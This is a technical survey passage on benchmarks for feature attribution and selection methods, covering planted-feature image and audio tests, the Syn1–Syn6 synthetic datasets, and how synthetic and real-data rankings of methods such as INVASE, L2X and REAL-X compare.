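A benchmark can also combine two pictures and let only one of them determine the label, instead of adding a small mark. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, in which each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which sets the class, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image.

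The networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Even so, the plain gradient and five other methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, highlighted both blocks. In a version with the digit always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. They proved it can occur in an idealised network trained on a simplified version of the data. In that network, the gradient was equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in all other blocks.

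Whether this is an error depends on what the attribution is meant to show. Drawing part of a digit over the pattern might well change the output, so the gradient can correctly show what the model is sensitive to and still mislead someone who wants to know which part of this image the model used. A benchmark that varies the position of the planted pattern should specify which of the two it tests.

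*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark that doesn't specify how much credit a region should get. Its 100,000 images combine ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every combination is equally common, so the object doesn't predict the scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

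| Network | Accuracy with both | Object on a grey background | Scene without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Each network needs one part of the image and can only guess without it. On the same image, a good attribution method should therefore assign more importance to the object for the first network than for the second. Among the methods that produce a heat map, Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, showed the largest difference.

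Yang and Kim also made a graded version by pasting dogs into every image of one to ten scene types. Dogs should matter less to the scene network as they appear in more scene types. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in one to six scene types, and by no more than two points when they appeared in seven or more. The change was closer to a sudden drop than a steady decline, so a benchmark should compare attributions with the measured accuracy losses, not the intended order of importance.

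The methods ranked differently on their other tests. The plain gradient was one of the two best at giving a pasted object less attribution than the scene pixels it covered, but it was poor at distinguishing between the two networks. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges even when the dog mattered little.

Domeniconi and colleagues made composite images with one label each. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes used the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new. The shapes varied in size, position, colour and rotation, and some were very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

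The researchers scored each map by its cosine similarity to a mask of the shape, which is 1 for a perfect match. This assumes that the network uses the whole shape. If it recognises a triangle from one corner that makes up a quarter of the shape, a map that evenly marks just that corner is correct but scores 0.5. The researchers then used these scores to judge evaluation metrics that need no ground truth. Average Drop, a common metric based on how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts remain, agreed least with the masks.

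### ChaosMining's images and sounds

Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, hid a 32 by 32 picture inside a 224 by 224 background, so only 2% of the pixels were relevant. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the small picture was either in the centre or at a random position. They scored each method by drawing the smallest rectangle around its 1,024 highest-ranked pixels, then dividing the area this rectangle shared with the small picture by the total area the two covered.

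The table shows the results for one network, ResNet18. Feature ablation scores blocks of pixels by overwriting them.

| Background | Position | Accuracy | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Centre | 77.4% | 0.678 | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.677 |
| Noise | Random | 76.3% | 0.659 | 0.393 | 0.287 | 0.321 |
| Flowers | Centre | 80.4% | 0.745 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.825 |
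| Flowers | Random | 77.6% | 0.637 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.381 |

Moving the picture lowered accuracy by at most three points but more than halved feature ablation's score. One likely reason is that the small picture no longer lines up with the blocks. The other methods also did worse, which is consistent with the leakage in BlockMNIST. The rectangle is a harsh measure, since one stray pixel in the corner of the image can lower the score for a centred picture from a perfect 1 to about 0.06.

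Two of the eight networks, AlexNet and VGG13, never got above 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. These networks hadn't learned to use the planted picture, so their attribution scores aren't evidence about the quality of the attribution methods.

The audio test has ten channels. The first contains a spoken command and the rest contain random noise or rainforest recordings. With the rainforest recordings, a convolutional network reached 82.5% accuracy. The gradient put 72% of its attribution on the speech channel and Integrated Gradients put 34% there, compared with the 10% expected if attribution were spread evenly. When Shi and colleagues varied the position of the speech, none of their models learned the task, so they dropped that test.

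### Labels computed from real inputs

A researcher can also keep the inputs unchanged and compute new labels from a few features. For example, the label could be 1 whenever the pixel in row 14, column 14 of an MNIST image is brighter than 127, or whenever a particular ISOLET feature is above its median. Chen and colleagues did the same in their gene test, generating a drug response from 40 real genes. The inputs stay realistic, and the rule determines the label exactly.

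But other features can stand in for the ones in the rule. If two ISOLET columns have a correlation ρ and follow a joint normal distribution, they fall on the same side of their medians with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

A model that never uses the column in the rule could be 86% accurate with a single substitute whose correlation with that column is 0.9, and 95% accurate if the correlation is 0.99. Several substitutes would probably allow higher accuracy. To find what accuracy would prove that a model relies on the rule's columns, the researcher has to train a good model without them and measure its accuracy.

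Substitutes also make the correct attribution ambiguous. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 is above its median and 0 otherwise, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. In one example, x1 is above its median, and x2 is high enough that, given x2 alone, the probability of this is 90%. The model's output is 0.5 above its average, and Shapley values divide that difference between the features. The interventional version gives all of it to x1. The observational version gives 0.3 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, even though the model never uses x2.

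One way to handle this ambiguity is to build the labelling rule from columns that have no close substitutes. Another is to accept any member of a correlated group as correct, though the benchmark then needs a cut-off for membership. Shuffling the chosen columns before computing the labels removes the ambiguity altogether, but it creates some unnatural combinations of values.

### A plant for ISOLET

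A patch makes no sense on ISOLET, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated. The closest precedent is a table that Ross and colleagues built by joining four flower measurements to 30 tumour measurements, with the classes matched. Their network averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Both sets of columns predict the label, so this design has the same weakness as Decoy MNIST.

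Qin and colleagues planted a cleaner feature in recordings of mouse movements. In half of each user's recordings, they replaced 16 points with short horizontal and vertical segments that kept the same start and end. A classifier recognised the altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy. VIBI, which trains a selector and a predictor together, reached 97% from the points it selected. None of those points were in the altered stretch, which shows that its accuracy must have come from the selector encoding the label in its choice of points.

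For ISOLET, shuffled columns and the majority rule from the five-pixel test can be combined:

1. Choose five columns with few repeated values. Shuffle each one separately across all 7,797 recordings.
2. Call a value high if it is above its column's median. Discard the letter labels and label a recording 1 if at least three of its five values are high, and 0 otherwise.
3. Shuffle five more columns in the same way, but don't use them in the rule.
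4. Leave the other 607 columns unchanged and keep the official training and test sets.

Shuffling breaks the link between the five columns and everything else in a recording, so neither the letter nor the speaker's voice helps to predict the new label. Each column keeps its original values, and therefore its variance, so a variance filter can't find the planted columns. The five unused columns are controls for methods that favour columns merely because they don't correlate with others.

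A model that ignores any of the five planted columns has an expected accuracy of at most about 81%. With 1,559 test recordings, the standard deviation of the accuracy is about one percentage point, so a model that scores 85% almost certainly uses all five. If the network can't reach 85%, the researcher can plant three columns instead, which lowers the limit to 75%. When the model uses every planted column, the true positive rate and the false discovery rate are both fair measures. Selecting k = 5 columns at random would find 0.04 planted columns on average.

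Each planted column predicts the label to some extent by itself, so a simple F-test could find all five. To test whether a method can find features that matter only in combination, a benchmark can set the label to 1 when exactly one of two shuffled columns is high, so that neither column predicts the label alone. Neither design suits methods that ignore labels, such as the standard concrete autoencoder.

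### Checks before scoring

Before scoring any method, the researcher should test the trained model on three altered versions of the test set. The table applies when there are two equally common classes and the model is nearly 100% accurate on the normal test images.

| Change to the test images | If the model uses only the plant | If it uses only the original content |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the plant | About 50% | No change |
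| Keep only the plant | No change | About 50% |
| Swap the plant between classes | Near 0% | No change |

Keeping only the planted feature, removing it, and swapping it are all necessary tests because a model can use both the planted feature and the original data. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images whose designers treated the background as the correct answer because it perfectly predicted the animal. A network trained on those images was accurate with the background alone, but also with the animal alone. Keeping only the background would have made the answer key look right, while removing it would have shown that the network could also use the animal. Swapping the background shows which source the model follows when the two conflict.

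Each change should produce inputs that resemble the training data. To keep only the patch, the researcher can copy its nine pixels onto a randomly chosen digit instead of blacking out the original digit. On ISOLET, the researcher can copy the five planted values into another recording. To remove the planted values, the researcher can shuffle them across the test set, keeping those from the same image or recording together.

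If a model passes these checks, the patch determines its predicted class, but attribution methods usually explain a probability or a raw class score. That score may still vary with the digit even if the prediction never changes. The researcher can measure this variation by placing the same patch on many different digits. If the score varies widely, some attribution outside the patch is correct, so a method should not be expected to place 100% of its attribution inside the patch.

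The patch is also small enough that we can test exactly which of its pixels a particular model uses. Nine pixels that can each be black or white have only 512 combinations. Running the model on a sample of digits with each combination shows whether it needs one pixel, several or any of the nine, and the benchmark can use that result as the ground truth for that model.

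## Running fully synthetic tests

A researcher who plants a patch or column in real data has to prove that nothing else in the data predicts the label. A fully synthetic benchmark removes that step by generating every input and label from a known formula. The formula also determines which features are correct, separately for each example if necessary. But the inputs no longer resemble handwriting, clothing or speech.

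Researchers who develop instance-wise methods often use six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6, that *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) introduced. These resemble four datasets that *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used to test L2X.

### Six formulas and a switch

Each example has 11 inputs, x1 to x11, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula turns some of them into a number U, and the label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^U). The table lists the formulas as Ellinson and colleagues write them.

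| Dataset | U | Correct features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | x1·x2 | 1, 2 |
| Syn2 | x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | −10·sin(0.2·x7) + \|x8\| + x9 + e^(−x10) − 2.4 | 7 to 10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | 1, 2, 11 or 3 to 6, 11 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | 1, 2, 11 or 7 to 10, 11 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if x11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | 3 to 6, 11 or 7 to 10, 11 |

The first three datasets test global selection because the same features matter in every example. In the last three, x11 determines which formula applies, so the correct features differ between examples.

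Simple methods fail on these formulas for different reasons. Neither x1 nor x2 alone predicts the label of Syn1. The squares in Syn2 and the absolute value of x8 in Syn3 don't depend on the sign of the input, so a linear model can't detect their effect. This fits the Lasso's results in tests by Ellinson and colleagues, where it found none of the correct features in Syn1, half in Syn2 (random choice would find 36%) and three-quarters in Syn3.

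The ground truth includes every feature in the active formula, however little it matters in a given example. If x1 is 0.01 in Syn1, the product x1·x2 almost always lies between −0.03 and 0.03, so the label is practically a coin toss whatever x2 is. A method that leaves out x2 in that example is still penalized, even though x2 provides no useful information there.

### Scoring one example by hand

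Suppose that in an example from Syn4, x11 is 0.6 and x3 to x6 are 0.5, −1.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Since x11 is positive, the Syn2 formula applies:

U = 0.25 + 1.00 + 2.25 + 0.04 − 4 = −0.46

The label is therefore 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.46)), or about 61%. The correct features are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 11. A method that selects features 3, 4, 5 and 9 finds three of the five, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 60%. One of its four selections is wrong, so its false discovery rate (FDR) is 25%. The benchmark averages both rates over the test examples, usually 10,000 of them.

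Methods that need a fixed k can't get a perfect score on Syn4 or Syn5. With k = 5, a method has to select two wrong features whenever only three are correct, so its average FDR is at least 20%. With k = 4, it has to select one wrong feature in those cases and miss one whenever five are correct, so its average FDR is at least 12.5% and its average TPR is at most 90%. INVASE and REAL-X choose the number of features themselves, so these limits don't apply to them.

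Chance scores are also high with so few inputs. On Syn4, choosing five of the 11 features at random gives a TPR of 45% and an FDR of 64%. Ellinson and colleagues ran L2X on Syn4 with k = 5 and got a median TPR of 44% and a median FDR of 65%, no better than random selection.

### How often a method selects the switch

x11 is one of the correct features in every example of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, so a perfect method always selects it. Jethani and colleagues report the percentage of examples in which each method selected x11. REAL-X scored 100% on all three datasets, while INVASE scored between 38% and 47%. L2X scored 24% on Syn4, 31% on Syn5 and 62% on Syn6.

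A low rate with accurate predictions suggests encoding, since the method is using the switch without selecting it. L2X's rates are harder to interpret because it was limited to four features on Syn4 and Syn5 and five on Syn6. When five features are correct and the limit is four, L2X has to leave one out even if it encodes nothing. However, a random choice of four features would include x11 in 36% of examples, more often than L2X did on Syn4 and Syn5.

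A low switch rate is better evidence of leakage than a high rate is of its absence. In tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues, TabNet selected the switch in about 99% of examples on both Syn4 and Syn5, though it clearly leaked in their ten-bit test. The switch rate only measures how often a method leaves out the switch, so a method that passes can still encode something else.

Omitting the switch feature, x11, also lowers the TPR by a predictable amount. A selector trained jointly with its predictor can leave out x11 whenever x11 is on one side of zero, as the section on instance-wise selection explained. If it finds every other correct feature, its TPR on Syn4 and Syn5 is 90% when it omits x11 from samples with five correct features, and 83.3% when it omits x11 from samples with three. On Syn6, its TPR is 90% either way. Ellinson and colleagues measured a median TPR for INVASE of 90% on Syn4,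 83% on Syn5 and 90% on Syn6. When they added the missing x11 by hand, all three rose to at least 99.8%, so omitting the switch accounts for practically all of INVASE's misses.

INVASE can omit the switch more often than this. In a single set of runs with a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs of inputs, it selected x11 in only 6% of examples on average.

### One dataset, four sets of results

Peng and colleagues, who proposed the copula method, copied the scores of the other methods from the INVASE paper. Later papers reran the same methods, and the results for Syn4 differ widely.

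| Method | Experiment | TPR | FDR | Switch selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Yoon and colleagues | 79.5% | 21.8% | not given |
| L2X | Jethani and colleagues | 78.5% | 22.0% | 24% |
| L2X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 79.2% | 34.7% | 57% |
| L2X | Ellinson and colleagues | 44% | 65% | about 58% (Syn4 to Syn6) |
| INVASE | Yoon and colleagues | 99.8% | 10.3% | not given |
| INVASE | Jethani and colleagues | 80.6% | 1.3% | 41% |
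| INVASE | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 91% | 10.2% | 56% |
| INVASE | Ellinson and colleagues | 90% | 4% | about 51% (Syn4 to Syn6) |
| REAL-X | Jethani and colleagues | 98.4% | 10.7% | 100% |
| REAL-X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 99.9% | 41.9% | 100% |
| REAL-X | Ellinson and colleagues | 98% | 15% | 100% |

INVASE's original TPR of 99.8% conflicts with all three later experiments. Missing the switch feature, x11, lowers a method's TPR on that example by at least 20 points. INVASE lost only 0.2 points on average, so it can have missed the switch in at most 1% of examples, but the later experiments found that it missed it in roughly half. Its original scores on the other two switch datasets, 84.8% and 90.1%, do look consistent with missing the switch about half the time.

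L2X's scores vary partly because the experiments used different budgets, meaning the number of features selected per example. The two experiments with the higher FDRs used five. Jethani and colleagues used four, and the original experiment's reported TPR of 79.5% also fits a budget of four. With five selections, its FDR of 21.8% would mean 3.9 correct selections per example, and its TPR would have to be at least 97%.

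Budgets can't explain the differences for INVASE and REAL-X. Jethani et al. and Oosterhuis et al. used the same penalty per selected feature on Syn4 (0.2 for INVASE and 0.05 for REAL-X), but Oosterhuis et al. reported FDRs about eight times as high for INVASE and four times as high for REAL-X. The network designs differed slightly, and training length and random variation may also have contributed. A new method's score should therefore be compared with baselines that the same researchers ran on the same data, preferably with equal tuning effort.

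### The same names for different formulas

All the papers that use Syn4 give the same formula for it, so the variation in the table has other causes. Their formulas for Syn2 and Syn3 differ, and the differences in Syn3 carry over to Syn5 and Syn6.

| Paper | Squared inputs | Formula with the sine |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (L2X) | x1 to x4 | −100·sin(2·x1) + 2\|x2\| + x3 + e^(−x4) |
| Jethani and colleagues (REAL-X) | x3 to x6 | −10·sin(0.2·x7) + \|x8\| + x9 + e^(−x10) − 2.4 |
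| Peng and colleagues (copula) | x1 to x3 in Syn2, x3 to x6 in Syn4 and Syn6 | −10·sin(2·x7) + 2\|x8\| + x9 + e^(−x10) |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues (SUWR) | x3 to x6 | As in the copula paper, but without the exponential that turns U into e^U |

The REAL-X version uses sin(0.2·x7) instead of sin(2·x7), which makes x7 much easier for a linear method to detect. For normally distributed inputs, sin(0.2·x7) is almost a straight line and has a correlation of 0.9999 with x7, while sin(2·x7) rises and falls several times over the usual range of x7 and has a correlation of only 0.38.

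The REAL-X formula subtracts a constant of 2.4, which brings its average close to zero and helps to balance the two classes. The copula version averages 3.2, so its labels lean towards 0. In the L2X version, the sine term has an absolute value above 5 in about 97% of examples, while the other three terms together average 3.2. The sine term's input therefore determines most labels, but the answer key still requires all four inputs.

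As printed, the copula paper's formula for Syn2 uses three correct features instead of four. The SUWR paper's formula for Syn3 doesn't always give a valid probability. If x7 is 0.785 and the other inputs are 0, the term added to 1 in the denominator is −9, so the probability is 1 / (1 − 9), or −12.5%. Both are probably misprints, and the experiments may have used the intended formulas. But a reader who rebuilds the datasets from the papers will get different tests.

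Chen and colleagues describe their switch dataset inconsistently. Their definition uses features 2 to 5 to generate the label when the switch comes from the distribution centred at 3, but their list of correct features assigns those features to the distribution centred at −3. Anyone who generates labels from the definition and scores selections against the list would mark every correct selection of these features as wrong.

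Ellinson and colleagues describe their datasets as the same as those of both Yoon and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, but they can't match those of Chen and colleagues, which have ten inputs and a switch centred at 3 or −3. The scores that Peng and colleagues copied for Syn2, Syn3, Syn5 and Syn6 are likewise comparable with their own only if both experiments used the same formulas. Publishing the code that generates the data and a checksum of the resulting file would let readers check whether two experiments used the same data.

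### More inputs and correlated inputs

Researchers often make these tests harder by adding 89 inputs unrelated to the label. In the original INVASE results, TPR stays at or near 100% and FDR at or near 0% on Syn1 to Syn3 with all 100 inputs. On Syn4, however, TPR falls from 99.8% to 66.3% and FDR rises from 10.3% to 40.5%. The method can evidently reject noise, but on Syn4 it also has to learn which of two formulas applies, with only about half of the 10,000 training examples for each.

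The copula method's TPR on the 100-input Syn4 is much better, at 94.5%, but about two in five of its selections are wrong (an FDR of 40.3%). A benchmark that reported only TPR would miss these errors.

Peng and colleagues also tested correlated inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further step along the list. INVASE's TPR on Syn1 was 69.3%, compared with 100% for independent inputs, and its FDR on Syn3 was 72.5%, compared with 0%. Correlation probably explains some of the difference, but Peng and colleagues ran the correlated test themselves and copied the scores for independent inputs. Running both versions with the same code would isolate the effect of correlation.

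Ellinson and colleagues did this for their own method, Hide&Seek, by raising the correlation between every pair of inputs from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Hide&Seek selected the switch in more than 99.4% of examples at every level. This is good evidence against this form of leakage, but it doesn't address the selective use of favourable values described earlier.

### Other ways of knowing the answer

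Syn1 to Syn6 establish which inputs affect the label, but not which inputs a trained model uses. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained one network on all 11 inputs and another on only those that affect each example's label. They measured the chance that each network ranks a random example labelled 1 above a random example labelled 0, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Syn4, the network trained on all the inputs scored 0.558, and the one trained on only the relevant inputs scored 0.818.

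The first network had hardly learned the label formula, so the ground truth is a poor guide to which features it used. Other synthetic tests avoid this problem by specifying something besides the formula, but each relies on its own assumption.

| Construction | What is known | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a formula | Which inputs affect the label | That the model has learned the formula, if the test is of attribution |
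| Inputs from a known distribution | The exact Shapley values of a given model | That the chosen version of the Shapley value is the right target |
| Weights set by hand | Every calculation in the model | A definition of importance, and that the results carry over to trained networks |
| Removal of parts from generated inputs | How the output changes without each part | That the replacement is neutral and the parts act separately |
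| A few useful inputs among many noise inputs | Which inputs affect the label | That the examples are numerous enough to reveal them |

### Exact Shapley values

XAI-Bench (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) draws its inputs from distributions such as a multivariate normal. Observational Shapley values depend on the distribution of the unknown inputs given the known ones. Researchers have to estimate that distribution on real data, but it has an exact formula when the inputs are multivariate normal.

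Take a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 whose two inputs each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The correct observational score for x1 is

w1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(w2·x1 − w1·x2)

If the model uses only x1 (w1 = 1 and w2 = 0), the correlation is 0.8, and the inputs are x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the observational version attributes 1.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2. The interventional version attributes 2 to x1 and 0 to x2. An attribution tool that computes the interventional version perfectly would therefore show an error of 0.4 on each feature if the benchmark's answer key used the observational version.

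The exact calculation also limits the size of the test because it covers every subset of the inputs, which means 2,048 subsets for 11 inputs and about 10^236 for MNIST's 784 pixels. There is a shortcut for linear models but not for ordinary networks.

### Models with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* (2023), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, goes further by setting the network's weights by hand, as Lee and colleagues do in XAI-Units. But even complete knowledge of a network doesn't give every input one correct score. Consider two small networks with inputs that are 0 or 1. The first computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1 (a logical AND). The second computes max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if at least one of them is (a logical OR). When both inputs are 1, four standard definitions give these scores:

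| Definition | AND: x1, x2 | OR: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when one input is set to 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value, with 0 for unknown inputs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A third input with a weight of zero would score 0 under all four definitions. Hand-set networks are therefore most convincing as a test of whether a method gives credit to inputs that don't affect the output, because the definitions agree on those inputs. For inputs that interact, the benchmark's report must state which definition it uses, and methods built on another definition will score lower even when they correctly compute what they were designed to compute.

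Hand-set networks are also smaller and more orderly than trained ones, so a method that passes tests on them may still fail on a large trained network. Failing these tests does show that a method is flawed.

### Generated images, time series and tables

The 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti applies its removal-based definition of importance, given earlier, to binary images, time series and tables. Removal is cleaner on generated data than on photographs. For example, replacing a shape in a binary image with plain background can still produce an image that the generator might have produced. A time series or table has no obvious background, so the choice of replacement value matters more.

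This definition treats the first row of the table above as the ground truth, so it assigns no credit to either input of the OR network. A benchmark built this way should either avoid groups that can substitute for one another or also remove groups in combination and publish those results.

### Patterns hidden among noise

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods for detecting nonlinear signals* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic datasets that hide a few useful inputs among many irrelevant ones. The label depends nonlinearly on the useful inputs. For example, it may depend on whether the point given by two inputs lies inside a ring, or on whether two inputs fall on the same side of a threshold (XOR). Most of the neural selection and attribution methods had serious difficulty with these datasets. Random forests, the related attribution method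 TreeSHAP, mRMR and LassoNet did best overall.

The XOR problem shows why noise inputs make useful ones hard to find. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, each with two useful inputs and 2,000 noise inputs. Every input is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label is 1 when the two useful inputs have the same sign. Each useful input alone matches the label in about 50% of examples. The best noise input will match it in about 55% by chance, so a method that screens inputs one at a time will probably discard both useful ones.

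The information is nevertheless easy to find by testing pairs of inputs. There are about two million pairs, and the best wrong pair will match the label by chance in about 58% of examples, compared with 100% for the right pair. Checking them all takes about two billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. A benchmark can include this search as a control before scoring any method. If the search finds the right pair and a neural method doesn't, the data contained enough information and the method failed to use it.

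## Whether synthetic and real-data results agree

Results on synthetic datasets such as Syn4 are useful if methods that do well on them also do well on real data such as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET. Few studies run the same methods on both kinds of data, and in those that do, the two rankings agree only partly. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies usually score methods differently on synthetic and real data.

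### What changes between the two settings

| Property | Syn1 to Syn6 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | ISOLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 11, independent | 784, correlated | 617, correlated |
| Relevant inputs | 2 to 5 per example | Unknown, probably hundreds of weak ones | Unknown, probably hundreds of weak ones |
| Training examples per input | 909 | 77 | 10 |
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Label noise | Heavy | Little | Little |
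| Usual scores | TPR and FDR | Accuracy | Accuracy |

The labels of Syn1 are so noisy that even a model using the true formula would get only about 63% of them right. Networks reach 99% on MNIST, so accuracy can fall much further there when a method selects poor features.

Discarding inputs also affects accuracy differently on synthetic and real data. Removing irrelevant inputs can greatly improve a network's predictions on Syn4, but on MNIST a well-trained network is usually most accurate with every pixel. No other input can replace x1 in Syn1, while many MNIST pixels have close substitutes.

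### Instance-wise methods on both kinds of data

Jethani and colleagues ran four instance-wise methods on Syn4 to Syn6 and on MNIST. The second and third columns are averages over the three synthetic datasets. The third column shows how much accuracy drops when EVAL-X, their separately trained evaluator, replaces the method's own predictor.

| Method | TPR, synthetic | Loss under EVAL-X, synthetic | Accuracy under EVAL-X, MNIST | Own accuracy, MNIST |
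|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 96.2% | 0.7 points | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| INVASE | 82.4% | 2.8 points | 50.3% | 93.1% |
| BASE-X | 81.3% | 2.3 points | 56.9% | 92.8% |
| L2X | 80.2% | None | 11.4% | 96.0% |

Synthetic TPR has a rank correlation of 0.8 with MNIST accuracy under EVAL-X but −0.2 with the methods' own MNIST accuracy, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and −1 means one reverses the other. Readers of a benchmark that reported only own accuracy would therefore have concluded that synthetic results don't transfer.

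Four methods are too few to establish much, because two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). The lower three methods are also within 2.2 points of one another on TPR. The firmest result is that REAL-X comes first on both synthetic and real data, but EVAL-X may favor it because EVAL-X trains on random masks in the same way as REAL-X's predictor.

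In a third comparison from the same study, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Their average ranking matched the order of MNIST accuracy under EVAL-X, with REAL-X first and L2X last.

L2X finds about four-fifths of the relevant features in synthetic data, but on MNIST its selections encode the digit. EVAL-X showed almost no sign of this problem on the synthetic data, where L2X lost no accuracy. This is partly because the pressure on L2X to encode depends on how many features it can select, and that number differed greatly between the two tests. On synthetic data, the researchers tuned L2X for the highest accuracy, which led to four or five of 11 inputs. On MNIST, they looked for the smallest adequate mask, which led to one pixel in 784.

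In the SUWR study by Oosterhuis and colleagues, REAL-X predicted poorly on both synthetic and real data, though its accuracy on real data appears to conflict more sharply with its feature selection on synthetic data. It selected between 97% and 100% of the relevant features on Syn4 to Syn6, yet it was less accurate than the concrete autoencoder, a global method, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On the three synthetic datasets, it scored 0.788 on average for telling the two labels apart, where guessing scores 0.5. The other four methods scored between 0.815 and 0.841.

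REAL-X therefore predicted poorly on both synthetic and real data. Its high TPR didn't reflect this, because TPR doesn't count the irrelevant features that REAL-X also selected. Only SUWR and REAL-X were tested on both kinds of data, which is too few methods for a meaningful rank correlation. Oosterhuis and colleagues left L2X and INVASE out of the image tests because of the encoding that Jethani and colleagues had found.

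The copula paper's synthetic and real-data results are harder to compare. On the real datasets, Peng and colleagues report only accuracy and use a version of their method with a fixed k, whereas the version they tested on synthetic data chooses the number of features for each example. Good recovery on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that the fixed-k version selects the right pixels.

Synthetic and real-data results agree in one comparison. On 100 correlated synthetic inputs, removing the copula cut TPR from 92.0% to 48.5% on Syn4 and from 90.1% to 50.0% on Syn6. Removing it also lowered accuracy on MNIST. The copula clearly helps the method find relevant features in the synthetic test, which makes it more plausible that better selection caused the MNIST gain, though encoding could still explain it.

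### Twenty-one methods compared

The largest direct comparison is by Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*. They tested 21 selection and attribution methods on five synthetic datasets and 11 public ones, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET.

Four of the synthetic datasets mix two to six relevant inputs with up to about 2,000 independent noise inputs, with only 1,000 examples. If p inputs are relevant, a method's score is the fraction of them that it ranks in its top p. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ISOLET, the researchers trained a random forest on the top-ranked half of the features and combined two measures of its predictions into a score with a maximum of 1.

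The table includes every method with scores on all three datasets except the ten attribution methods applied to a standard network, which all scored about the same on the synthetic data. This leaves nine methods. The synthetic column shows each method's average score over the four synthetic datasets and all numbers of noise inputs.

| Method | Relevant inputs found, synthetic | ISOLET | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
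|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest importance | 82.2% | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| mRMR | 67.0% | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.958 |
| LassoNet | 56.4% | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.962 |
| Relief | 48.5% | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| Mutual information | 47.8% | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 47.0% | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| DeepPINK | 31.2% | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.962 |
| CancelOut (softmax) | 30.8% | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
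| FSNet | 21.3% | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.944 |
| Rank correlation with the synthetic column | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

None of these three correlations is good evidence for or against transfer. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the real-data scores differ too little for a weaker correlation to count against transfer. Six methods tie at 0.997 on MNIST. The methods kept half the pixels, or 392, and an earlier study got 84% accuracy with just 50 random pixels, so almost any 392 should do well. Comparing the methods at k = 20 or 50 would have tested transfer much better.

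The methods' scores can differ widely on a harder test. On Madelon, an artificial dataset among the 11 public ones, scores ranged from 0.606 to 0.965 when the researchers kept only 20 of the 500 features.

The synthetic and public datasets agree more on the best and worst methods than on those in the middle. Random forest importance had the best average on both, although scoring the public datasets with random forests may have favoured it. FSNet and the concrete autoencoder were the bottom two on both.

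Two methods account for most of the disagreement. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for a random forest, ranked second on the synthetic data but fourth from last on the public datasets. On COIL-20 it scored 0.272, while the importance scores from the same kind of forest reached 1.000. A random half of the pixels would probably score far higher than TreeSHAP did, so its low score seems more likely to come from a fault in the run than from a weakness of Shapley values.

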